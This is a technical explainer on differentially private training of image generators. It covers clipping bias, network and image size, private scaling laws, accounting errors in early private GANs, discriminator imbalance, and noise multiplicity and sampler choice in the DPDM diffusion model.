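Noise averages out over many steps, but the error from clipping doesn't. Suppose nine images each pull a weight down by 1 and a tenth image pulls it up by 10. The true sum is +1. Clipping at C = 1 shrinks the tenth gradient to 1, so the sum becomes −8 and the weight moves down instead of up, however many times the step is repeated.

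A larger C reduces this bias but adds noise. To find the best compromise, let G be the sum of the gradients longer than C, and U the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length one. Clipping replaces G with CU, so the expected squared error, including the noise, is

‖G − CU‖² + σ²C²d.

While the same images remain clipped, the error is smallest at

C = U·G / (U·U + σ²d).

The best C is smaller when there is more noise or the network has more weights, and larger when gradients are longer. Rehn and colleagues found that stronger privacy can increase the best C, even though it adds noise. In their experiments on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, gradients were longer at small ε because the noisier network had learned fewer of the images. The longer gradients raised the best C more than the added noise lowered it.

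Clipping also reduces the relative influence of difficult images, because it shortens their long gradients more than the short gradients of images the network already handles well. On SUN397, a small C mainly reduced the influence of the hard classes, and a larger C improved accuracy on them while slightly lowering it on the easy ones. If generators behave similarly, unusual images would be the first to disappear from their output. That would fit the low recall of several methods in the benchmark, although experiments on classifiers can't confirm it.

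Dockhorn and colleagues set the clipping threshold C to 1 for their diffusion models and found that a smaller value made little difference, while a larger one made the results much worse. Once C exceeds the length of most gradients, raising it adds noise without adding signal. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues set C to 0.001 because they had observed that gradients in diffusion models are usually short, especially when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

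### Larger networks

Since the limit falls with √d, a smaller network seems safer. Dockhorn and colleagues got better results with smaller networks across their experiments. Their networks had under 2 million weights, while the best non-private generator for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained a network of 80.4 million weights on public images, and it reached an FID of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10. They contrast this with the 97.7 that Dockhorn and colleagues reported without pretraining. Pretraining probably helps because the network then needs only limited adjustments, so a noisy signal in relatively few directions can be enough.

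Gong and colleagues varied network and batch size together for PrivImage, which also starts from public images. They report downstream accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10:

| Network size | Accuracy with batches of 4,096 | Accuracy with batches of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million weights | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| 11.1 million weights | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| 19.6 million weights | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| 44.2 million weights | 79.5% | 79.5% |

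The paper attributes the dip at 19.6 million weights to noise and concludes that large networks need large batches. The results support this only weakly. The bigger batch recovered 2.8 points at that size but made no difference for the largest network, where the noise should have mattered most. By the single-step formula, going from 3.8 to 44.2 million weights cuts the limit by a factor of 3.4 at the same σ and batch size, yet accuracy rose slightly. Differences of a point or two may also be chance. Larger networks didn't reliably help the GANs in the benchmark either, which ranged from 3.8 to 19.4 million weights.

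### Larger images

Image size had a much stronger effect. Gong and colleagues generated CelebA faces at three resolutions, all at ε = 10:

| FID on CelebA | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over methods | 87.5 | 188.4 | 218.4 |
| PrivImage | 11.3 | 23.6 | 106.3 |
| PDP-Diffusion | 8.1 | 91.7 | 121.1 |
| DPDM | 28.8 | 106.7 | 210.8 |
| DP-GAN | 31.7 | 395.0 | 320.2 |
| Private Evolution | 22.0 | 26.8 | 59.4 |

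Average downstream accuracy fell from 84.0% to 76.6% and then 65.6%, on a task with only two classes. The first FID average is probably too high. It includes a score of 346.6 for the DP-NTK method, but the benchmark's main results list 227.8 for the same setting. Using the lower figure would reduce the average to about 78 and make the decline in image quality at higher resolutions look steeper.

Gong and colleagues explain that larger images have more complex spatial structure, so learning them takes more precise gradients, which the noise disrupts. They add that higher resolution usually needs more weights or more training steps. In this test, however, they kept the default 3.8 million weights, so growth in d can't account for the decline. The networks may have been too small for the larger images. Without results from the same networks trained without noise, we can't separate the effect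 of network size from the effect of privacy.

Gradient noise may be only part of the cause. Private Evolution adds noise to votes instead of gradients, but its FID still rose from 22.0 to 59.4. The increase was much smaller than DPDM's, which is consistent with noisy training being especially difficult at high resolution.

### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law, fitted to many training runs, predicts a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. McKenna and colleagues fitted one for private text models by training versions of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, at 18 noise-batch ratios and without noise. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps would produce each ratio. They assumed that batch size affects the loss mainly through the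 noise-batch ratio, and expected this simplification to understate the benefit of larger batches.

For the same amount of computation, the best private models were typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million weights with privacy and 10 billion without it. Private models also needed far more training text for their size, typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight for ε between 1 and 10, compared with about 20 in ordinary training. Even at ε = 1,000, the pattern was closer to that at ε = 1 than to that of training without privacy.

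With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Lowering it further required more data or a larger ε. Increasing computation, data or the privacy budget (ε) alone soon brought little benefit, but increasing all three together kept reducing the noise. Less suitable combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps needed 5 to 100 times as much computation as the best one.

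*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used a refined version of this law to train a language model with a billion weights. The model trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 text sequences and σ = 0.614, at ε ≤ 2 per sequence. Its final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The model is large and its ε is stricter than most image generators use, but by the formula for a single step, its signal-to-noise ratio could be as high as 27, because the dataset was enormous. Even so, the team considers the model about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

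The privacy accounting is the same for scans as for sentences, so a hospital with a few thousand scans will soon reach the point where larger batches no longer reduce the noise in each step. The advice to use a much smaller network is less likely to apply to images, because McKenna and colleagues trained every model from scratch, and the image results above suggest that a large network can work well if it was pretrained on public images.

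## Noise in adversarial training and the first reports of blur

Most early private image generators were GANs, and the first reports that privacy noise blurs images came from experiments with them. In a GAN trained with DP-SGD, the noise directly disturbs only the discriminator, which then gives the generator poor feedback. Later experiments showed that much of the damage in early private GANs came from the resulting imbalance between the two networks, and that developers could correct it without weakening the privacy guarantee.

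### The DPGAN experiment

Xie and colleagues built their 2018 method, DPGAN, on the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator (often called a critic) scores each image instead of classifying it as real or fake. Training the discriminator widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and training the generator narrows it. If the score cannot change too steeply between similar images, the largest possible gap is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

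The original Wasserstein GAN limits the discriminator's steepness by clipping its weights. After every step, it moves any weight outside a fixed range, here −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of the range. Xie and colleagues also relied on weight clipping for privacy. They argued that bounded weights and pixel values keep each image's gradient below some length c_g, so the gradients themselves did not need clipping. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc_g to the sum of the gradients, much as DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC.

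They trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits with batches of 64 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The discriminator took five noisy steps for each of the generator's 500,000 steps, or 2.5 million in all.

Xie and colleagues supported their report of blurrier digits with a figure that shows each generated digit beside its three nearest training images by pixel distance. They included these neighbours to show that the distortion came from the noise and not from poor training images. They also took the differences between the generated digits and their neighbours as a sign that the model had not memorized its data, although a handful of samples can't rule out copies among the model's other outputs.

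Xie and colleagues also plotted the estimated Wasserstein distance every 100 generator steps. It fell and then levelled off at every setting, but it fluctuated more with more noise, especially in the second half of training. They thought weight clipping might explain the peaks that often appeared after the curve had levelled off. These curves are weaker evidence about the images than the samples are, because the estimate comes from the noisy discriminator, and a jump may reflect a change in the discriminator rather than in the digits.

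Finally, they tested whether the generated digits were useful for training classifiers. They trained generators on one digit at a time, then used the generated images to train classifiers to tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and 4 from 5. Each classifier was trained on 2,000 generated images per digit and tested on real images. They repeated this 100 times at each of four settings, ε = 11.5, 3.2, 0.96 and 0.72. As ε rose, accuracy increased and generally varied less between repetitions. Results were best for 0 and 1, whose shapes differ most clearly.

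After comparing the pictures, Xie and colleagues recommended that ε be "tuned in a large range to guarantee good quality of generated images". From the classifier results, they concluded that quality suffers little once ε is above a threshold, which they placed somewhere between 3 and 11 for the digits 0 and 1, and they recommended choosing a value above it.

The range from 3 to 11 is an imprecise threshold because it is roughly the gap between two of the team's settings, 3.2 and 11.5, with nothing tested in between. It also comes from the easiest of the three pairs. The digit images printed in the DPGAN paper may not illustrate this threshold. Gong and colleagues list 9.6 and 29.0 as the smallest and largest ε used there for image synthesis, which suggests that the images came from weaker privacy settings than most of the classifier results.

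### Checking the ε values

There is a more serious problem with the privacy accounting. DPGAN sets its noise multiplier by the formula

σ = 2q·√(n_d·log(1/δ)) / ε,

where q is the chance that an image enters a batch and n_d is the number of discriminator steps per generator step. Here q is 64/60,000, or about 0.0011, and n_d is 5. The table gives the σ that follows for each ε, and the σ that the same formula would require if it counted all 2.5 million discriminator steps. These are calculations from the published settings, not values that Xie and colleagues report.

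| Stated ε | σ, counting 5 steps | σ, counting all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 0.0014 | 1.0 |
| 3.2 | 0.0051 | 3.6 |
| 0.96 | 0.017 | 11.9 |
| 0.72 | 0.022 | 15.9 |

The values in the middle column are far too small. At σ = 0.022, an image whose gradient reaches the maximum length shifts the sum by about 45 standard deviations of the noise, so the noise does almost nothing to hide the image's presence. δ is too small to cover this failure, because an image's chance of entering any one batch is about a hundred times δ.

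The formula gives such small values because it covers only one round of training, in which the discriminator takes five steps and the generator takes one. The paper's lemma limits the guarantee to the data used in that round. But training runs for 500,000 rounds, and the average image enters a batch about 2,700 times. Xie and colleagues extend the guarantee to the finished generator by citing the post-processing rule. That rule covers computations that don't use the private data again, but every new discriminator step does use it.

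The formula also relies on a theorem whose conditions are not met. Abadi and colleagues prove their result only for ε below some constant times q²T, where T is the number of steps. With T = 5, q²T is about 0.0000057, so the constant would have to exceed 126,000 even for the smallest ε in the table. *On Connecting Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Differential Privacy* (2017) restates the lemma behind the theorem with its full conditions. The lemma requires σ to be at least 1, and it bounds the moments of the privacy loss only for whole-number orders up to σ²·log(1/(qσ)). At σ = 0.022 this limit is about 0.005, which is below 1, so the lemma bounds no moments.

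Training on one digit at a time, as in the classifier experiment, would leave about 6,000 images per digit. With the same batch size, q would be ten times larger, but σ would still be at most about 0.22.

Counting every step multiplies σ by the square root of 500,000, or about 707, which gives the more ordinary values in the last column. An independent result from *Private GANs, Revisited* suggests that these values are about right. Its baseline uses batches of 128, σ = 1 and 450,000 discriminator steps on the same digits, and has ε = 10 under a proper privacy accountant. The formula gives ε = 9.7 for the same settings when every step is counted.

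The noise in DPGAN's digits was not necessarily negligible. The amount added was σc_g, and c_g could be much larger than a typical gradient because it adds up a worst case over all the weights. Schwabedal and colleagues point out that the DPGAN paper does not describe how the noise was scaled with c_g, and that its public code leaves this part out. With weights up to 0.01 and the stated bound on the activation functions, the derivation of c_g also assumes at most 100 units in a layer, which is narrow for an image network.

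The visual trend can still hold, because σ is inversely proportional to ε in the formula. The settings labelled as more private did have more noise, and their digits were blurrier. But the ε values given for those digits are not valid guarantees, so the threshold between 3 and 11 can't be used to judge how much privacy a usable generator can offer.

### Errors in other early work

Other early methods had problems like DPGAN's. Schwabedal and colleagues reviewed two of them, and their findings show how easily a private GAN can be trained with less noise than its stated ε requires.

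In a 2017 method for generating blood-pressure records, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues clipped the average gradient of a batch rather than each record's gradient. This limits the length of the whole step but not how much of it can come from a single record. The published results may still be correct, because the team used batches of one, where the average gradient is the same as the record's own gradient.

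The other case, a 2018 image generator by Zhang and colleagues, was worse. A stray factor in the public code made the noise eight times too small at a batch size of 64. The code also clipped the gradients of different groups of weights separately, which left the combined gradient about ten times longer than normal clipping would. Schwabedal and colleagues concluded that the reported privacy analysis did not apply, and they did not compare their results with that paper's.

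### A plateau and a sudden drop

Schwabedal and colleagues then ran experiments on MNIST. They used a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty instead of weight clipping. The penalty is a loss term that discourages the discriminator's score from changing too sharply as the image changes. They trained the discriminator with DP-SGD, which clipped its gradients and added noise to them. They measured quality by the Inception Score but computed it with a classifier trained on digits, so the earlier objection that Inception has no classes for digits does not apply. The score can still be high if every 7 looks alike, provided that the samples are clear and include all ten digits.

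On this scale, which ends at 10, the real training digits scored 9.73 and the best GAN without privacy noise scored 8.51. With σ below 0.9, the private GAN's score rose during training and levelled off at about 7.2. Reducing σ further made little difference to this level and mostly increased the privacy budget used to reach it. The plateau held over a tenfold range of ε.

At σ = 1.0 the best score was only about 3, and further training raised it slowly. Schwabedal and colleagues suggest that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients had become too low for training to find good weights. The large fluctuations in the score fit this explanation.

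However, the limit of 0.9 does not apply to every model, because the effect of a given σ on quality depends on the batch size and the number of weights. Other teams have since trained good private GANs on the same digits with σ at 1 and even 4. The abrupt drop in quality is the more useful finding. Raising σ slightly to save some of the privacy budget may remove most of the quality, and even a large reduction in σ may bring no improvement.

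The clipping norm, C, mattered less. Scores were similar at C = 0.1 and C = 1, but lower at C = 100. This is because the team used the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If every image's gradient is longer than C, clipping shortens them all to length C. The noise is also proportional to C, so Adam divides C out and its exact value doesn't matter. At C = 100, not every gradient is longer than C, and the larger C mainly adds noise.

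The team also varied network size, measured by the number of filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer. Networks with 32 filters scored higher than smaller or larger ones. Without privacy noise, the larger networks showed no such drop in score. Schwabedal and colleagues think a larger network's gradient tends to be longer because it has more entries, so clipping removes more of it. They expected this to be a major obstacle for detailed images, which usually need larger networks.

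### Restoring the balance between the two networks

A GAN improves only while its discriminator can tell real images from generated ones. *Private GANs, Revisited* argues that DP-SGD disrupts this by adding noise to the discriminator's updates but not the generator's, so the discriminator falls behind while the generator keeps learning from it at full speed.

The team measured this on MNIST with a convolutional GAN whose discriminator had 1.72 million weights. Without privacy noise, the discriminator's accuracy was about 60%. With noise and one discriminator step per generator step, its accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, at the start of training and never recovered.

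The simplest remedy was to train the discriminator for more steps between generator steps. This does not use more of the privacy budget, because the total number of noisy discriminator steps stays at 450,000. The generator takes fewer steps, for example 9,000 when there are 50 discriminator steps for each generator step. The table shows the results for a target of ε = 10.

| Training on MNIST | FID | Downstream accuracy |
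|---|---|---|
| 1 discriminator step per generator step | 205.3 | 40.3% |
| The same, with σ lowered from 1 to 0.45 | 127.1 | 57.5% |
| 50 discriminator steps per generator step | 18.5 | 93.0% |
| Larger batches, with σ and the ratio retuned | 13.2 | 94.0% |
| Larger batches and an adaptive ratio | 12.8 | 95.1% |
| No privacy noise | 3.4 | 97.0% |

Reducing the noise per step also helped the discriminator, as expected (second row), but each step then used more of the budget. At σ = 0.4, the lowest value in the search, only 360 discriminator steps were possible. Changing the ratio made much better use of the same ε.

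The best ratio of discriminator steps to generator steps depends on the data and the other settings. On FashionMNIST it was about 100 to 1. On MNIST, a ratio of 200 to 1 was too high because the generator ran out of steps before it had finished learning. Without privacy noise, taking ten discriminator steps per generator step worsened the FID from 3.4 to 8.3 and reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 91.3%. The extra discriminator steps therefore seem to help by compensating for the noise, not because GANs generally need more discriminator training.

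A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained a GAN without noise, saved it at three points and resumed training from each with noise added. With few discriminator steps per generator step, the discriminator became less accurate and the images got worse, even though both networks had started in good condition. With 50 steps, the discriminator stayed about as accurate as in training without noise, and the images kept improving.

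The imbalance also produced mode collapse. With a ratio of 10, the digits were best after 50,000 discriminator steps, when the run had used an ε of only about 2.85. By 150,000 steps, the model had used more of its privacy budget but its images were worse, and many of the 6s and 7s were slight variations of a single image. Comparing only finished runs would hide this decline and make it look as if the privacy setting itself had ruined the images.

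Larger batches help by making each discriminator step more accurate. The best result with 2,048 images per batch used σ = 4 and needed only five discriminator steps per generator step. Without privacy noise, the same increase in batch size hardly mattered.

The adaptive method starts with a ratio of 1 and raises it whenever the discriminator's accuracy falls below a chosen level. Checking that accuracy on real images would use some of the privacy budget, so the program checks it only on generated images, which uses none of it under the post-processing rule. Adapting the ratio also avoids a long search for the best fixed value.

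At a target of ε = 1, the gains were less consistent. The adaptive method improved the FID from 111.1 to 52.6 and accuracy from 76.9% to 81.3%. But larger batches with a fixed ratio lowered accuracy to 67.5%, and the three runs differed widely. The best private GAN still had a much worse FID than the diffusion model of Dockhorn and colleagues, which reached 23.4 at the same ε.

Private GANs also still produced poor images of faces. On CelebA at 32×32 pixels and ε = 10, the improved GAN had an FID of 170.8, compared with 30.0 without privacy noise and 21.1 for the private diffusion model. The GAN's images were still fairly useful, since a classifier trained on them identified gender in 82.4% of real photographs.

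Earlier papers had reported an FID of 179.16 for a GAN trained with DP-SGD on MNIST at ε = 10. The same basic method reached 18.5 at the same privacy level with a better ratio of discriminator to generator steps, so most of the poor image quality that researchers had attributed to DP-SGD on MNIST was avoidable.

### Moving the noise away from the discriminator's weights

Before this remedy was known, several teams tried to improve private GANs by adding the noise elsewhere. Developers usually publish only the generator, so the discriminator doesn't have to be private as long as everything it passes to the generator is. *GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) used this to train the discriminator on the private images without noise.

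The generator learns from the pixel gradient, which describes how the discriminator's score would change if each pixel of a generated image changed slightly. GS-WGAN clips this gradient and adds noise to it. The program then works out how to change the generator's weights by the chain rule of calculus:

weight gradient = (clipped pixel gradient + noise) · J,

where J describes how the generated image changes with each of the generator's weights. J does not involve any private images, so it needs no noise. For an MNIST digit, the pixel gradient has only 784 entries, one per pixel, whereas the discriminator in *Private GANs, Revisited* has 1.72 million weights.

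GS-WGAN also loses less information to clipping. With an ordinary GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of about 12, with a standard deviation of 10, so clipping at a typical value such as 4 would remove much of the information. They used a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, which pushes the length of the pixel gradient towards 1. They could then set the clipping bound C to 1 without searching for a value, and clipping changed the gradients very little.

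In this method, each generated image in a batch passes back a separate noisy gradient, so the privacy loss per step, before any reduction from sampling, grows in proportion to the batch size. To reduce this loss, Chen and colleagues divided the training data among many discriminators and had the generator learn from a randomly chosen one at each step. A thousand discriminators gave a good compromise on MNIST, but each had only 60 real digits to learn from.

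At ε = 10, GS-WGAN reached an FID of 61.34 on MNIST, compared with 179.16 for a GAN trained with DP-SGD. Classifiers trained on its digits were 80% accurate, compared with 63% for those trained on the DP-SGD GAN's digits. This comparison is weaker evidence for moving the noise than it first appeared, because the DP-SGD GAN took only one discriminator step per generator step, according to *Private GANs, Revisited*. The better-balanced version has an FID of 18.5, well below GS-WGAN's. DP-GAN also did better than GS-WGAN on MNIST in the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, with an FID of 30.3 against 47.7.

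*DPAF* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) adds some of the noise inside the discriminator during the forward pass, before any gradient is computed. The early layers turn each image into a set of features. DPAF rescales these to limit each image's contribution, sums them over the batch, and adds noise to the sum. The later layers receive only this noisy sum, so under the post-processing rule they can train without more noise. The early layers still need DP-SGD, but their gradient has fewer entries than the whole discriminator's, so clipping does less damage.

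Adding up features makes it hard to choose a batch size. A larger batch gives a larger total, which the noise disturbs less, but it blends so many images that their features become hard to distinguish. It also leaves fewer training steps for the same number of passes through the data. Lin and colleagues deal with this by training different parts of the discriminator in different ways.

They designed the method for larger images and tested it at up to 128×128 pixels. On 64×64 CelebA faces at ε = 1, they report a 14.57% improvement in gender classification over the best earlier method. They acknowledge that private diffusion models, which do not train two networks against each other, handle the noise better.

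### How a private GAN compares today

Gong and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues for the method they call DP-GAN, but it differs from the 2018 system in almost every respect. It uses a more modern GAN design, whose discriminator has 1.6 million weights. It clips gradients instead of weights, as DP-SGD requires, and trains on MNIST for about 2,200 steps with batches of 4,096. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the original DPGAN, but they show what a GAN can do with sound privacy accounting.

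At ε = 10, its CelebA faces had nearly as good an FID as those of the diffusion model DPDM at 32×32 pixels, but a far worse one at 64×64. Downstream accuracy in classifying gender fell from 89.2% at the smaller size to 61.8% at the larger, which made the larger images practically useless for this task. Several other methods that failed on these faces scored between 61% and 62%, which is probably what a classifier gets by always choosing the more common gender.

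Gong and colleagues also report downstream accuracy at two values of ε, which makes it possible to see how much each type of model gains from weaker privacy:

| Dataset | DP-GAN, ε = 1 | DP-GAN, ε = 10 | DPDM, ε = 1 | DPDM, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.4% | 92.7% | 89.2% | 97.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 71.8% | 70.3% | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.2% | 30.5% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
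| EuroSAT | 39.4% | 38.2% | 48.8% | 72.8% |
| CelebA (32×32) | 77.9% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Camelyon | 83.2% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 79.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 67.2% |

At ε = 1, the diffusion model and the GAN had almost the same average accuracy. Raising ε to 10 improved the diffusion model's average by about ten percentage points but the GAN's by little more than one, and the GAN's accuracy fell slightly on four of the seven datasets. Some of these differences may be chance, but the pattern resembles the plateau that Schwabedal and colleagues found and the runs in *Private GANs, Revisited* that collapsed with most of their privacy budget unused. Once the noise is moderate, the instability of adversarial training, which a larger ε can't fix, seems to limit a private GAN more than the noise does.

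## Noise in the training of diffusion models

A diffusion model trains a single network, and every training example comes with a correct answer. Privacy noise makes that network less accurate, but it can't upset the balance between two competing networks as it can in a GAN, so a larger ε usually brings better images. Dockhorn and colleagues showed this with DPDM, the first diffusion model trained with DP-SGD. Its images of digits and small faces were much better than those of earlier private GANs. It failed on varied colour photographs, and in later tests at ε = 1 the advantage over GANs was smaller than the early results suggested.

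### A target that doesn't move

The network in a diffusion model is called a denoiser. It receives a training image x with Gaussian noise n added, along with the diffusion noise level s, which is the standard deviation of n. DPDM's denoiser D tries to recover x, which is equivalent to predicting the noise, because subtracting the noise gives the image. The loss is

λ(s) · ‖D(x + n, s) − x‖²,

where λ(s) sets how much an error at each noise level counts.

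Training a diffusion model is a regression problem whose correct answer, x, doesn't depend on what any other network has learned. If privacy noise moves the weights in a bad direction, later steps still pull them towards the same answers. A GAN has no fixed target. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of model on MNIST and attributes the unstable training of private GANs to noise in the discriminator. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, tracked FID during training at ε = 1 and also found diffusion models more stable than a GAN.

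Stable training can still end with a poor denoiser. In *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026), the loss of private diffusion models levelled off at a higher value when σ was larger. The experiment used the PrivatePower dataset and σ between 0.03 and 0.2, far less noise than DPDM needed for its guarantees.

Dockhorn and colleagues also prefer diffusion models because a denoiser should have a simpler function to learn than a GAN's generator. The denoiser makes only a small improvement each time, whereas the generator has to produce the finished image in one pass. This simplicity matters when the privacy budget allows few training steps and favours small networks.

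One experiment tested whether a diffusion model's denoiser learns a simpler function than a GAN generator. Both networks had about 265,000 weights and were trained on points in a plane, arranged in nine clusters. The experiment measured how strongly each network's output reacted to small changes in its input. The denoiser reacted much less, so it had learned a smoother function. This supports the claim that denoisers learn simpler functions, but the experiment used no privacy noise and no images.

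A fixed training target doesn't by itself protect a model from noise. A variational autoencoder also learns by comparing its output with a known image, yet it was the first model to fail in Arroyo Galende and colleagues' experiment with 100 images of digits. The diffusion model also did worse than the GAN. As the noise rose from 0 to 0.4, the diffusion model's FID rose from 66.9 to 182.8, while the GAN's rose from 50.0 to 94.9. The comparison puts the diffusion model at a disadvantage, because the noise disturbs its whole network but only the GAN's discriminator, and equal noise doesn't mean equal ε. Still, a hundred images seem too few for the advantage of regression to show.

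### One training step of DPDM

DPDM combines a small network, large batches and a clipping norm of C = 1 with ordinary DP-SGD. What it changes is how the program computes each image's gradient:

1. Make K noisy copies of the image, each with its own diffusion noise level and its own noise.
2. Run the denoiser on all K copies and average the K losses.
3. Compute one gradient from this average, and only then clip it.

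The team calls this averaging noise multiplicity. With s_k and n_k for the level and noise of copy k, the loss for one image becomes

(1/K) · Σ λ(s_k) · ‖D(x + n_k, s_k) − x‖².

Ordinary diffusion training draws one random noise level for each image at each step (K = 1). The loss then depends heavily on the level drawn, but this variation averages out over a very long training run. In private training, every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so it is better to average the loss over several noise levels within each step.

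If the loss from one noisy copy of an image has variance v, the average of K independent losses has variance v/K, because summing them multiplies the variance by K and dividing the sum by K divides the variance by K². The same holds for the gradient before clipping, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Dockhorn and colleagues confirmed this by redrawing the noise on one MNIST image 1,000 times for each value of K. The gradients varied much less when K was large.

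The extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee because the program averages their gradients before clipping. Each image therefore contributes one gradient of length at most C, however many copies the program makes. If the program instead clipped the gradients of the K copies separately and added them up, one image could contribute up to KC, and hiding it would take K times as much noise.

Averaging before clipping also preserves more of the useful gradient. Suppose an image's average gradient has length 1, and the random choice of diffusion noise adds an error of length 3 at right angles to it. With K = 1, the total length is about 3.2, so clipping to 1 leaves a useful part of 0.32. With K = 32, the error shrinks to 0.53, the total length is 1.13, and the useful part after clipping is 0.88. The privacy noise is the same in both cases, so the ratio of signal to privacy noise is nearly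 three times as high with K = 32.

The team measured the effect at ε = 1:

| K | FID, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | FID, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% | 72.5 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 60.1 | 93.1% | 61.4 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 57.1 | 92.8% | 61.1 | 77.0% |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% | 58.2 | 77.4% |
| 16 | 36.9 | 94.2% | 58.5 | 78.8% |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 | 77.1% |

On MNIST, using 32 copies more than halved the FID. On FashionMNIST, three quarters of the improvement came from the second copy. Each additional copy helps less because 16 copies (K = 16) already remove 94% of the variance that comes from the diffusion noise. More copies can't reduce the privacy noise or the differences between images.

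The denoiser has to process every copy, which adds computing time. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors for the digits and four days for the faces. Dockhorn and colleagues consider the extra computing worthwhile, because the privacy budget usually limits the number of training steps more tightly than computing power does.

Researchers have continued to use noise multiplicity since DPDM. *DP-DocLDM* (2025) uses DPDM's training algorithm to generate images of documents, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, names noise multiplicity as a way to improve private diffusion models. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) describes later work that improved results further by also altering the image in each copy, for example by flipping it. Altering the images enriches the training data, a separate benefit that the 1/K proof doesn't cover.

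### Quality at three privacy settings

With K = 32 or similar settings and a sampler tuned for FID, DPDM reached an FID of 61.9 on MNIST at ε = 0.2, 23.4 at ε = 1 and 5.01 at ε = 10. On FashionMNIST, the scores at the same ε values were 78.4, 37.8 and 18.6. On CelebA faces at 32×32 pixels, they were 71.8 at ε = 1 and 21.1 at ε = 10. On both MNIST and CelebA, lowering ε from 10 to 1 meant roughly seven times as much privacy noise. This made the FID about five times worse on the digits and three times worse on the faces.

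Dockhorn and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, either on MNIST digits generated by DPDM or directly on the real digits with DP-SGD. The networks trained on generated digits were more accurate, with 86.3% against 69.9% at ε = 0.2 and 98.1% against 96.4% at ε = 10. The directly trained classifiers used the same batch size, number of passes and clipping norm as the generator, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. For logistic regression, a simpler classifier with few weights, direct training was more accurate at every ε tested.

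Accuracy also fell by similar amounts for most digits as ε shrank, so the loss wasn't concentrated in a few difficult classes. This result is weaker evidence about variety within a class.

### Which diffusion noise levels to train on

High diffusion noise hides everything in an image except its broad layout, so a denoiser learns overall shape at high noise levels and fine detail at low ones. The designer chooses how often to train at each level, and the best choice depends on the privacy budget ε.

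Dockhorn and colleagues compared four published recipes, each of which sets the form of the denoiser, the weights λ(s) and how often each noise level s is drawn. Two did poorly throughout. The other two, v-prediction and EDM, have nearly the same denoiser but draw different noise levels. Their formulas imply that s is above 1 in about half of v-prediction's draws, compared with 16% of EDM's. With pixel values between −1 and 1, noise at that level hides most of the picture. Even after accounting for the different weights λ(s), high noise levels count about twice as much in v-prediction as in EDM.

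| Recipe and ε | FID, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | FID, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v-prediction, 0.2 | 97.8 | 84.4% | 115 | 71.8% |
| EDM, 0.2 | 119 | 49.2% | 93.5 | 66.6% |
| v-prediction, 1 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 | 77.1% |
| EDM, 1 | 34.2 | 94.9% | 47.1 | 79.4% |

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* explains that at ε = 0.2, privacy noise makes even the broad layout hard to learn, so it helps to spend more of the training on it. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. On MNIST, EDM's digits were so badly formed that a classifier trained on them got half of the real ones wrong. The FID results are mixed, because EDM scored better on FashionMNIST even at ε = 0.2. At ε = 1, the denoiser could learn the layout either way, and EDM's extra training on detail gave it a small advantage on MNIST and a larger one on FashionMNIST. DPDM therefore uses v-prediction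 at ε = 0.2 and EDM at the other two settings.

### Correcting errors while sampling

During generation, the program lowers the noise level in small steps. At each step, the denoiser estimates the clean image, and the program moves the current image part of the way towards that estimate. A deterministic sampler adds no new noise, so early errors in the denoiser's estimates carry into the later steps.

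A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise during sampling and then removes it. The fresh noise partly covers earlier errors and gives the denoiser another chance to correct them. This matters most when the denoiser is inaccurate, as it is after private training. At each step, the team's best sampler, Churn, raises the noise by a chosen percentage and then reduces it to below its level before the step.

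| Sampler on MNIST | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | FID 120, accuracy 84.8% | FID 50.4, accuracy 94.9% | FID 10.9, accuracy 97.7% |
| Stochastic, standard | FID 97.8, accuracy 84.4% | FID 34.2, accuracy 94.9% | FID 6.13, accuracy 97.5% |
| Churn, tuned for FID | FID 61.9, accuracy 71.9% | FID 23.4, accuracy 93.4% | FID 5.01, accuracy 97.3% |
| Churn, tuned for accuracy | FID 104, accuracy 86.3% | FID 35.5, accuracy 95.3% | FID 6.65, accuracy 98.1% |

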